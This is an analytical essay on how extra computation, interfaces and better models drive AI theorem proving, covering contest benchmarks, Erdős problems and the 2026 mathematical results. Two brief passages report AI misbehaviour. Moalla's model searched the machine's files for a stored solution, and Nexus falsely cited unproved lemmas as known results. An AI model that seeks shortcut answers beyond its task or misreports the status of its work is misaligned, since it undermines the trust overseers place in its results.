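Repeated attempts help only if the correct proof can be recognised among the failures. Lean can do this almost perfectly. But suppose a judge reading proofs in ordinary language wrongly accepts one bad proof in a thousand. On a problem the prover solves once in 100,000 attempts, the judge will accept about a hundred wrong proofs for every right one, and more attempts won't change that ratio. Repetition therefore works on hard problems only if the checker's error rate is much lower than the prover's success rate.

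Lean can't check whether a formal statement expresses what a mathematician meant, and long searches tend to find loopholes. When Moalla and colleagues ran their prover on a Lean version of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, it found a short disproof because the statement omitted a standard condition on the spaces involved. Their model also searched the computer's files for a stored solution until they told it there wasn't one.

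### Small provers on easy and hard tests

In *EconProver*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) measured how the benefit of extra attempts declines on miniF2F, a set of school and Olympiad problems, using a 7-billion-parameter prover from DeepSeek. Writing proofs directly, without reasoning first, the prover solved 63.1 per cent of the problems with 8 attempts per problem and 65.6 per cent with 16. Going from 64 attempts to 128 added only 1.1 points. They call this a plateau, but they also report that going from 32 attempts to 8,192 added 7 points. That is an average of almost 0.9 points for each of eight doublings, so the gains slowed early and then shrank very little.

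They also compared the openings of up to 512 attempts at each problem and found that, after the first few dozen, new attempts mostly began like earlier ones. Many were therefore redundant, because the opening largely determines how the rest of a proof goes. If a prover nearly always begins with an induction that can't work, its p on that problem is tiny, even if it could easily finish the proof from a different start.

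Letting the prover reason at length before writing a proof took about ten times as many tokens (words or parts of words). This helped only modestly on the easier problems but a great deal on those from Olympiads and similar contests. With 32 attempts, the reasoning added 7.5 points, slightly more than the gain from 8,192 attempts without it, and used about 4 per cent as many tokens.

*OProver* (David Ma, Kaijing Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests a prover with 32 billion parameters on five sets of problems. After a failed attempt, the prover revises its proof using Lean's error messages and similar proofs from a library. The paper defines the budget as the number of separate attempts multiplied by the number of rounds in each.

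| Test | Solved with a budget of 8 | Solved with a budget of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 87.5% | 92.8% |
| ProverBench | 51.3% | 56.9% |
| ProofNet | 25.6% | 32.8% |
| MathOlympiadBench | 15.5% | 22.0% |
| PutnamBench | 6.4% | 11.3% |

On miniF2F and ProverBench, where the prover solved most problems with little compute, the curves flattened early. On the much harder PutnamBench, the gains stayed fairly steady across the whole range. The formula predicts this pattern. When p is very small, 1 − (1 − p)^k is close to kp, so doubling the number of attempts almost doubles the chance of a proof. Hard benchmarks have many such problems, so their gains continue after an easy benchmark has few left to solve.

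OProver's gains on PutnamBench were steady but slow, at about one percentage point for each doubling of its budget. At that rate, it would need about 90 more doublings to solve every problem. That rate is unlikely to hold for so long, but the estimate suggests that repeated attempts help little when a model is too weak for the benchmark. By contrast, GPT-5.5, a general model from OpenAI, solves almost all of PutnamBench for about $9 a problem.

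The best way to spend a fixed budget also depends on p. On the four easier tests, OProver did best with attempts of 16 rounds, the most its developers tried. But on PutnamBench, 32 attempts of 8 rounds solved 11.3 per cent of the problems, while 16 attempts of 16 rounds solved 10.7 per cent. *OProver* suggests that when success is rare, halving the number of attempts loses more than the extra rounds of revision gain. This is plausible, but the difference is only about four problems.

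### Two days of search on PutnamBench

ByteDance's *Seed-Prover 1.5* reports much longer searches. The full system writes a proof in ordinary language, turns it into a Lean outline made of lemmas, and then tries to prove each lemma. If it can't prove a lemma, it writes a new ordinary-language proof and outline for that lemma alone, and it can split lemmas this way up to four levels deep. If a lemma turns out to be false, it revises the outline. If the search still fails, it starts again from the original problem but keeps the lemmas it has already proved.

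The number of problems solved rose linearly with the logarithm of computation. Most of the solutions came in the first few hours, but some came as late as hour 53. The system solved 580 of the 660 problems, or 87.9 per cent, with a compute budget of ten days on one Nvidia H20 chip per problem. A plot of these solutions sorted by time would look like the TPTP library's plots for classical provers, flat at first and then steep. A developer who stopped after five hours could have wrongly concluded that the system had reached its ceiling.

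The straight line reflects more than repetition, because the restarted searches could use lemmas from earlier ones. A problem's chance of success could therefore rise during the run, whereas the formula for pass@k assumes it stays constant. The models that write the proofs and outlines also contributed. The Lean prover alone had solved 359 problems, with eight attempts of up to eight rounds each. ByteDance's team doesn't report how many the prover alone would have solved with as much computation as the full system.

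### AlphaProof Nexus on open problems

Contest problems have short proofs that a strong student can find in an afternoon, but nobody knows in advance whether an open problem has a short proof. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus on 353 open problems from the collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. The system solved nine of them, at a few hundred dollars of computation each. Two of the nine are parts of a question from 1970.

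In the simplest version of Nexus, the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro repeatedly edits a Lean file and reads the errors. If it hasn't finished by the end of a session, it leaves a note for the next session about what it has learned. The full system runs ten such workers at once. They share a collection of unfinished proofs, which a cheaper model ranks by how promising they look, and they can call AlphaProof to fill in gaps.

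Tsoukalas and colleagues had expected to need the full system, but when they later ran the simple loop on the nine problems that system had solved, the loop solved all nine. They tested the loop only on those nine, so the result doesn't show how it would have done across all 353. In the six cases they report in detail, the full system cost a fifth to a half as much as the loop on two hard problems and about twice as much on the other four.

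The full system was most useful on Erdős problem 125, which concerns sums of two numbers, one written with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and the other with only 0 and 1 in base 4. The question, open since 1996, was whether these sums make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to N, however large N gets. Nexus proved that they don't. Single runs of the full system, with its ten workers, succeeded half the time, compared with 10 per cent for groups of ten independent runs of the simple loop. On this problem, letting workers share their progress helped far more than adding independent ones.

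Repetition had diminishing returns on the other problems too. One run of the simple loop solved 36 per cent of the six problems on average, and ten runs solved 82 per cent. If the six had been equally difficult, ten runs would have solved 99 per cent. They solved fewer because p varied between problems. Extra runs were wasted on problems that the loop had already solved and rarely succeeded on the hardest.

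AlphaProof alone solved none of the nine, and neither did the simple loop with smaller Gemini models. An exact checker was also essential. In a sample of the failures, the system often reduced a problem to one unproved lemma that restated the goal. Sometimes it falsely described an unproved lemma as a known result from the literature. Lean rejected these arguments, though a hurried human reader might have accepted them.

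### A simple loop with stronger models

In October 2026, Moalla and colleagues at Meta published the most thorough test so far of how much a simple loop, in their case a program called h1, can do with more compute.

1. The language model edits a Lean file. Lean checks the file after every edit and returns the errors and the goals that remain. The model can also search Lean's library and test fragments of code.
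2. When the model submits the file, or runs out of turns, a separate program checks the proof against the original statement.
3. If the proof fails, a second call to a language model condenses the session into notes on what the prover has established and which approaches failed.
4. The model carries on from the same file with these notes, until the checker accepts a proof or the money runs out.

The program lets the model decide how to work, although its instructions recommend breaking complex proofs into lemmas. With GPT-5.5, h1 solved 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, which had grown since ByteDance's run. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, produced the previously mentioned scores of 90 out of 100 on FATE-X and 78 out of 100 on the research conjectures with known solutions. Each score comes from one run per problem.

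The two PutnamBench failures had different causes. The benchmark's maintainers later corrected the formal statement of one problem, after which h1 proved it in seven of eight new attempts. It proved the other problem in one of eight. A developer who saw only the original run might have blamed the model for both failures.

Some proofs took a very long time. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, h1 solved one FATE-X problem in round 546, after 95 hours. (A configuration error had switched off the notes in this model's runs on FATE-X and the research conjectures, so its scores there may be too low.) The longest successful run on PutnamBench took 1,123 rounds. A few hours of failure therefore don't show that running such a loop for longer would be useless.

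The solved research conjectures give the clearest comparison between spending more and using a better model.

| Model in h1 | Budget per problem | Problems solved out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Under $0.30 | 50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $4.89 | 64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $25 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $150 | 73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Under $9 | 66 |

Over these ranges, each doubling of the budget added about three problems for both DeepSeek's model and Gemini. That is better than AlphaProof's 1.4 on the same set, but the growth is still logarithmic. GPT-5.6 Sol matched Gemini's 66 solutions at about a third of the cost, and its final score of 78 was five higher than Gemini's score with $150. Prices are only a rough guide to computation because companies set their own margins, but a threefold difference in cost is large when doubling the budget adds only about three problems.

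h1 was much less successful on open problems. Moalla and colleagues chose 236 targets that the *Formal Conjectures* collection listed as open, and h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol settled eight. Two of the eight became provable only after the researchers corrected the formal statements. The other six include three conjectures about number sequences and one in quantum physics.

We can't treat eight out of 236, or Nexus's nine out of 353, as a success rate on open problems in general. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of language models in formal mathematics, makes this point about another project, which reported 13 results on 700 Erdős problems. Some of those results were solutions already in the literature, and the 700 were the problems that a database had labelled open. A problem may have that label because experts have tried hard and failed, or because nobody has looked at it for thirty years,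 so a low p means different things for different problems on the list.

### Longer attempts or more attempts

When a loop keeps its file and its notes, extra money can go toward continuing the current attempt or starting a new one. Moalla and colleagues compared the two options on the six Erdős problems that Nexus's developers had reported in detail, using the same Gemini model. They made 16 attempts at each problem.

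On five of the six, a single long h1 attempt succeeded 82.5 per cent of the time, at an average of $121 per success. Three attempts with Nexus's simple loop succeeded 75.4 per cent of the time at $191, and the full Nexus system succeeded 76 per cent of the time at $317. These averages exclude spending on failed searches. With that spending included, long h1 attempts cost $138 on average, while groups of three shorter h1 attempts cost $202 to do as well. At larger budgets, however, repeated attempts reached higher success rates than any single attempt.

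Starting afresh works well when an attempt either succeeds almost at once or gets stuck. Continuing is better when a proof needs many lemmas, because a new attempt would have to prove them again. Moalla and colleagues give an example of the first case, in which an attempt has an 80 per cent chance of finding a proof after spending $1, a 10 per cent chance of finding one after spending $100, and a 10 per cent chance of spending $100 without finding one. One attempt succeeds 90 per cent of the time and costs $20.80 on average. Two attempts side by side, stopping at the first proof, succeed 99 per cent of the time and cost an average of $9.92 in total, because one of them usually finishes quickly.

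h1 never solved the sixth problem, Erdős 125, which is included in the table. All 16 attempts ended when Lean timed out and h1 couldn't recover.

| Attempts per problem | Nexus, simple loop | h1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.7% | 68.8% |
| 3 | 63.4% | 79.7% |
| 6 | 76.1% | 82.9% |
| 10 | 81.8% | 83.3% |

With one attempt, the full Nexus system scored 71.7 per cent, slightly ahead of h1. With ten attempts, h1 solves five of the six problems almost every time and the sixth never, which gives 83.3 per cent. More attempts can't raise that figure while every run on the sixth problem crashes. A software fault causes this plateau, and repairing it might cost less than the computation used in the 16 failed attempts.

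### How much the interface matters

The same model with the same budget can do far better depending on the software around it. Moalla and colleagues compared h1 with AxProverBase, another simple loop, on 100 PutnamBench problems. Both used Gemini 3 Flash with a limit of $20 per problem. AxProverBase solved 18, and h1 solved 69, including those 18.

AxProverBase rewrites the whole proof after each round of errors, whereas h1 changes only the lines that need changing. On the 51 problems that only h1 solved, AxProverBase generated almost ten times as much text as h1. Many of its attempts also failed for non-mathematical reasons. In 42 per cent of the failures, the first error was an import of a part of Lean's library that didn't exist. This can't happen in h1, because its file imports the whole library from the start. On one contest problem from 1972, AxProverBase spent $20 on 287 attempts to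 get Lean to accept a proof, and 175 of them had a bad import. With h1, the same model solved the problem for 15 cents.

Several smaller choices also matter:

- Without tools for searching the library, testing fragments and inspecting definitions, h1 solved 49 of the 100 problems instead of 69. Any one of the search tools, or the tool for testing fragments, recovered most of the difference.
- When h1 wrote notes after every turn, it solved 50 problems. With ten turns between notes it solved 72, but with 200 it solved only 60, probably because models work less well with very long transcripts.
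- Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 89 problems at an average of $20.63 when set to think briefly at each turn, and 99 at $5.34 when set to think for longer.
- On the six Erdős problems, one attempt with detailed instructions did better than six attempts with a one-line request. The detailed version told the model, among other things, not to give up because a problem was open.

In the formula for pass@k, a better interface raises p for the same money. Extrapolating AxProverBase's curve would have badly underestimated Gemini 3 Flash. Any ceiling measured for a language model is therefore a ceiling for the model and its software together. Software improvements also count as changes of method, although they add no mathematical ideas.

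### Whether inference compute alone is enough

Moalla and colleagues conclude that "test-time compute alone reaches state-of-the-art results" in their simple loop, h1, and present this as support for Sutton's bitter lesson. Their evidence is strong for the comparison they set out to make, between a simple loop and elaborate systems that fix in advance how a model plans, divides and checks its work. On the 707 problems where they compared the two, they found only two that an elaborate system solved but h1, using the same model or its direct successor, did not. The models may have seen some of the problems during training, although GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out before the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, solved all six of that contest's problems.

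h1's results depended on more than inference compute. People designed the interface and rewrote the instructions after watching the model fail, and the models had already used an enormous amount of training compute before h1 began. Moalla and colleagues credit better models for the improvement in h1's scores, which makes it a return to training, since the loop did not change. The curves for a single model are the better guide to what today's models would do with a thousand times more inference compute. These curves rise by a few problems per doubling on research conjectures with known solutions, and nobody has published such a curve for a large set of open conjectures.

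Attempts to prove BurnsidePrimeDegree, a theorem about permutation groups from a test of PhD-level results, show the difference between more computation and a better prover. MerLean, an elaborate system using Claude Opus 4.7, proved it in just over three hours by breaking it into 32 parts. With the same model, h1 failed eleven times, using 255 hours and about $6,000. The researchers stopped its next run, with Opus 4.8, after it had spent $195 without finding a proof. When they kept the same loop but switched the model to GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 proved the theorem.

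## What the mathematical results of 2025 and 2026 show

Between July 2025 and November 2026, AI went from gold-medal scores at a school contest to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This was a leap in the range of problems that machines could solve. It is harder to say how much of it came from computation alone, since the models, their training and the number of agents working on a problem all changed.

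### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

In 2022 Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8 per cent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected more sudden progress, put it at 16 per cent or higher. People who discussed the wager disagreed about what a failure would mean. One thought models already had good intuitions and lacked only a search procedure like the one AlphaZero runs on top of its network. Another thought a failure would mean that models had to get bigger.

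The gold-medal score came in July 2025, at the last contest the wager covered. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's experimental model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, like the contestants, with no tools or internet access. It solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42 points. Only 26 of the 630 contestants scored higher. A Google DeepMind system got the same score. A year earlier, AlphaProof had needed up to three days for some problems. Yudkowsky had given this outcome about twice the probability Christiano had, so the result favours Yudkowsky but is only weak evidence about either man's wider views.

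The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold* says that OpenAI's model was a general reasoning system, not one built for mathematics, and that the reinforcement learning system used to train it had also helped train a general-purpose agent. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* says that three researchers did most of the final work in two months, using what OpenAI's larger teams had already built. As far as OpenAI has described the method, it relied more on training than on a new search procedure.

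Open problems followed in 2026.

- In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about the unit-distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. TensorFeed names Gowers as one of the mathematicians who checked the proof.
- Around the start of August OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. It put the cost of each at less than $2,000, as Willison (2026) noted, but didn't give the number of failures.
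- In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.
- On 6 October it released results on 372 open problems at once.
- In November came a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI.

Dean and Naibo observed that automation had settled no significant Π1 question (one that asks whether every natural number has a property a computer can check for each number). These results make that observation out of date, because the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a Π1 statement. A weaker result in the October release already had this form. It says that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the primes are spread out, has no zeros with real part above 7/8, and it has this form because a computer could in principle confirm any counterexample. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count only 78 counterexamples among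 the 372 results. Most of the rest are general proofs.

### Navier–Stokes with 10,000 agents

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The prize problem asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in finite time. OpenAI proved that this can happen if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which is one of the versions the prize rules accept.

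A few weeks earlier, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had proved a similar result for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction). They used publicly available models from Anthropic and OpenAI. After most of a year of slow progress, they had the main result on 15 August and a Lean proof a week later.

| Team | Equations | Outside force | Computation reported |
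|---|---|---|---|
| Alpöge and Buckmaster | Euler | Smooth | None |
| OpenAI | Euler | None | About 100 agents for 50 hours |
| OpenAI | Navier–Stokes | Smooth | About 10,000 agents for 88 hours |

The two teams proved different theorems, so we can't use the table to measure how much computation human expertise saved. Alpöge and Buckmaster didn't settle Navier–Stokes, although they believed they had a proof for an easier version. But they got most of the way with two people and ordinary tools because they started from a good idea. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had found a way to build a singularity from an infinite series of layers, each a smooth solution. The combined layers needed a rough outside force, whereas the prize problem requires a smooth one. Both AI-assisted teams relied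 heavily on this work. By the time Terence Tao discussed Alpöge and Buckmaster's result in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* on his blog, What's new, experts widely expected a smooth force to work for Navier–Stokes too.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a search that changed several times as it ran.

1. On 1 September OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that two Millennium problems had fallen. They set groups of agents to work on all the open ones and on some easier problems. Some groups tried to prove that Navier–Stokes flows stay smooth, and others tried to prove that they can break down.
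2. About 100 agents found that the Euler equations can develop a singularity even without an outside force.
3. The researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler proof. They also switched to a newer version of the model, which was still in training.
4. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. A group guided in this way found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write it in Lean.

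The Navier–Stokes proof took about 130 billion output tokens. The often-quoted figure of 300 billion covers every problem OpenAI tried. Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, so the proof's 130 billion would cost $6.5 million. OpenAI's executives spoke only of "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

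Nobody had ever put so many agents on one theorem, but computation is not the only factor that may explain the result. The model improved during the run, and people decided which problem to concentrate on and when to combine the groups' ideas. They also knew from the rumour that a breakthrough might be within reach. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw Alpöge and Buckmaster's work before its release, though it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. Scientific American reported that the Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to theirs, while the Euler proof was entirely different.

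OpenAI used some 170 billion tokens on its other problems and reported no solution to another Millennium problem from that run. This is only weak evidence that scale alone is not enough, because OpenAI moved agents away from those problems within days. But heavy computation did succeed where human theory and an easier result had already narrowed the search.

### Three hours per result

OpenAI said the October release came from the same internal model that produced the Navier–Stokes proof. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive subscription. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost all the results came from one agent and one prompt.

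Leech and colleagues estimate that three hours of ChatGPT Pro uses very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens. The 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes proof produced about 13 million tokens each. On that estimate, the proof took between 6,500 and 130,000 times as much computation as an average October result, which took about as much as one of those agents.

This average covers only the successes, and the model had tried about 4,000 problems. If each failure also took three hours, the total is 32 hours per success. Failures could easily have taken longer, because a model can stop once it finds a proof but may otherwise continue until it reaches a limit. If each failure took 30 hours, the total is about 300 hours per success. Even then, using the higher token estimate, each success uses about 2 billion tokens, less than a sixtieth of what Navier–Stokes took.

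The average has other problems. The October questions were presumably easier than Navier–Stokes, so the falling cost doesn't mean that proving the same theorem became 6,500 times cheaper. Some proofs also depend on others in the release, so their own computing times leave out part of the work. For example, the proof that no algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions uses two other new results. OpenAI also says the result on the zeta function didn't come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours.

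Still, more search per problem can't explain hundreds of results that each used so little search. An older model would probably have solved few of these problems in three hours, and the h1 experiments suggest that spending more would have improved its results only slowly. The simplest explanation is that the new model ranks good steps and lemmas much higher, so that p, the chance of success per attempt, rose from nearly zero to a substantial value on many problems at once.

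The unit-distance problem may be a direct example. MindStudio's *Did an Unreleased OpenAI Model Solve 10 Open Math Problems?* repeats a claim that a later model solves it in about 48 per cent of attempts. At that rate, there would be a 93 per cent chance that at least one of four independent attempts succeeds. But the claim is second-hand, and the later model might have seen the published proof during training.

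### The problems that remained

The 372 successes are 9.3 per cent of the approximately 4,000 problems the model tried. OpenAI counts 63 per cent of the successes as full solutions, and another 27 per cent settle special cases. So the model fully solved about 234 problems, or 6 per cent of the total. OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45 per cent, presumably for a different selection of problems.

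OpenAI hasn't published results of repeated runs on the same 4,000 problems, so we can't tell how many of the other nine in ten would be solved with more attempts. Ten attempts would produce results on far fewer than 62 per cent of the problems, because that figure assumes every problem has the same 9.3 per cent chance per attempt, and the chance varies between problems. It might even be zero for all the unsolved ones, in which case more attempts would solve none of them.

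There is better evidence on the threshold argument, which predicts that a well-guided prover will solve many problems at about the same time. Solving 372 in one release fits this prediction. But the problems weren't equally hard for people. They include 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models ranked as most important on one list. If OpenAI tried all 500, its model solved 18 per cent of them, compared with 8 per cent of the others. OpenAI may have worked harder on the famous ones, and an AI's ranking measures importance only loosely. Even so, a problem's fame seems to be a poor guide to how much computation it needs.

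### Where the better guidance came from

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). They measure pretraining by its loss, also called log-perplexity, which is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions.

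In November 2026 OpenAI published this measure for its models since GPT-3.5. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that progress in training better predictors is the key to understanding advances in AI, and that most other techniques harness the intelligence this produces. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (Overfeed.news, 2026) lists some of his figures. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, they convert as follows.

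| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| First model with groundbreaking mathematical results | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |

Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, is a kind of effective branching factor. A perplexity of 2.14 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.14 equally likely tokens. The drop in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 makes the model about 3 million times more likely to produce the actual text of a 100-token passage. The comparison with proofs is loose because OpenAI measured its loss on its own code, where many tokens are routine, and because a prover can succeed with many different proofs.

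*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a study by the research organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for this loss in 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At the new rate, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 takes less than five months, compared with almost three years at the old one.

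Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead. Under such a law, each tenfold increase in training compute removes a fixed percentage of the loss that can still be removed, so each increase removes less than the last. If a developer had been quadrupling its training compute every year, it would need at least seven quadruplings a year to make the loss fall seven times as fast with the same method. Its compute would have to grow more than 16,000-fold each year, which no company can sustain for long.

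The old rate may be a misleading baseline, which would weaken this apparently strong evidence for better methods. In *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it fixed the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and use computing capacity it already had. On this account, the acceleration is partly one-off catching up. Loss fell by an average of about 0.06 a year from GPT-3.5 to the model with a loss of 0.76.

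Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of how it was measured. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI's test set is small and that the company may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens.

Google DeepMind gave more credit to computation, attributing the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's report of October 2026. That supports the broadest reading of "compute alone" better than OpenAI's history does, though organisational investment presumably includes the people who improve the methods. Neither company has published an experiment that separates the effect of more compute from that of better methods.

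### What pretraining loss leaves out

Pretraining can't explain the Olympiad result. thezvi points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training and from longer reasoning. Models went from failing at elementary mathematics to a gold-medal score during that period. Better pretraining and the largest wave of open-problem results both came in 2026.

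The older models GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a general index of capabilities and o3 scored 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, compared models that anyone can download. With the loss held fixed, their capabilities still improved about half as fast as those of the best such models. He is unsure whether the same rate applies to the leading companies' private models.

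Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that an earlier acceleration coincided with more inference compute, more reinforcement learning and models that write out their reasoning. All three changes arrived within a few months, so their effects are hard to separate. One index, based on a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that recent training had not focused on such restricted conditions.

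The sharp change in OpenAI's loss doesn't appear in broad indices of AI capabilities either. METR's researchers tentatively attribute this to differences in how well models use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If they are right, a model could gain little on a test with short answers and a great deal on a problem that allows hours of reasoning. This would resemble the interaction between solvers and hardware in the SAT experiment. The jump in mathematics would then come from training and inference compute together, and holding either one fixed would hide part of the effect.

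### Elliptic curves and an old technique

The search for elliptic curves of high rank went differently. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 2. A line through two rational points (points whose coordinates are whole numbers or fractions) usually meets the curve at a third, so a few rational points can generate infinitely many more. The rank is the number of independent rational points needed to generate the rest, apart from a finite set. Nobody knows whether there is a limit to how high the rank can be.

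Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and people took another 18 years to reach 29. In August 2026 Claude found curves of rank 30 and 31, according to Spektrum's *KI findet die bisher komplexeste Kurve*. Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* reports that Claude beat the record within days. On 17 October theHigherGeometer (2026) announced that Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li had retaken the record with a curve of rank at least 32. Dujella's *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) gives 32 independent solutions and the curve's equation, which has coefficients of 71 and 106 digits.

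These searches used a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006. A mathematician starts with a family of curves that already have fairly high rank and looks for members with extra independent solutions. AI made the search much faster, but the three advances it produced relied on the same technique. In November, *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, headlined its article on the subject "Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits".

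The record rank rose from 29 to 32 in about two months, much faster than one step in 18 years, so search hasn't plateaued. Its limit is that new records don't settle whether ranks are bounded, since a curve of rank 32 leaves open whether one of rank 33 exists. Settling that question takes a general proof, and the models that found such proofs for other problems haven't found one here.

### What OpenAI hasn't published

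OpenAI's mathematics advisers had recommended that the company disclose the model, prompts and computing time behind its results, according to Huxiu's *AI平均3小时完成一个数学证明，科研进入大通胀时代？* (2026). OpenAI has released the average computing time and some statistics, but several gaps in its disclosure affect any estimate of how much computation contributed.

- OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much training compute went into its mathematical models. Without that figure, nobody outside the company can tell whether the new guidance came mainly from a larger training run or from a better recipe.
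- Only ten of the October results come with their prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning. The other prompts might contain hints that narrowed the search.
- The company hasn't said how long the failed attempts ran, so the real cost per success could be 30 hours of ChatGPT Pro or 300. A spokesperson also acknowledged that some of the successes may have taken several attempts.
- The computation behind the zeta-function result is unknown, as is the cost per problem of the 2025 Olympiad run.

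Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, thinks people should treat the claim about one agent and one attempt as unconfirmed until OpenAI releases the model and others can reproduce the results. He questions how much search the model needed, which people can't determine from a Lean proof. If outsiders get access, they could run the same model on the unsolved problems with ten, a hundred and a thousand times the computation, and plot how many more it solves.
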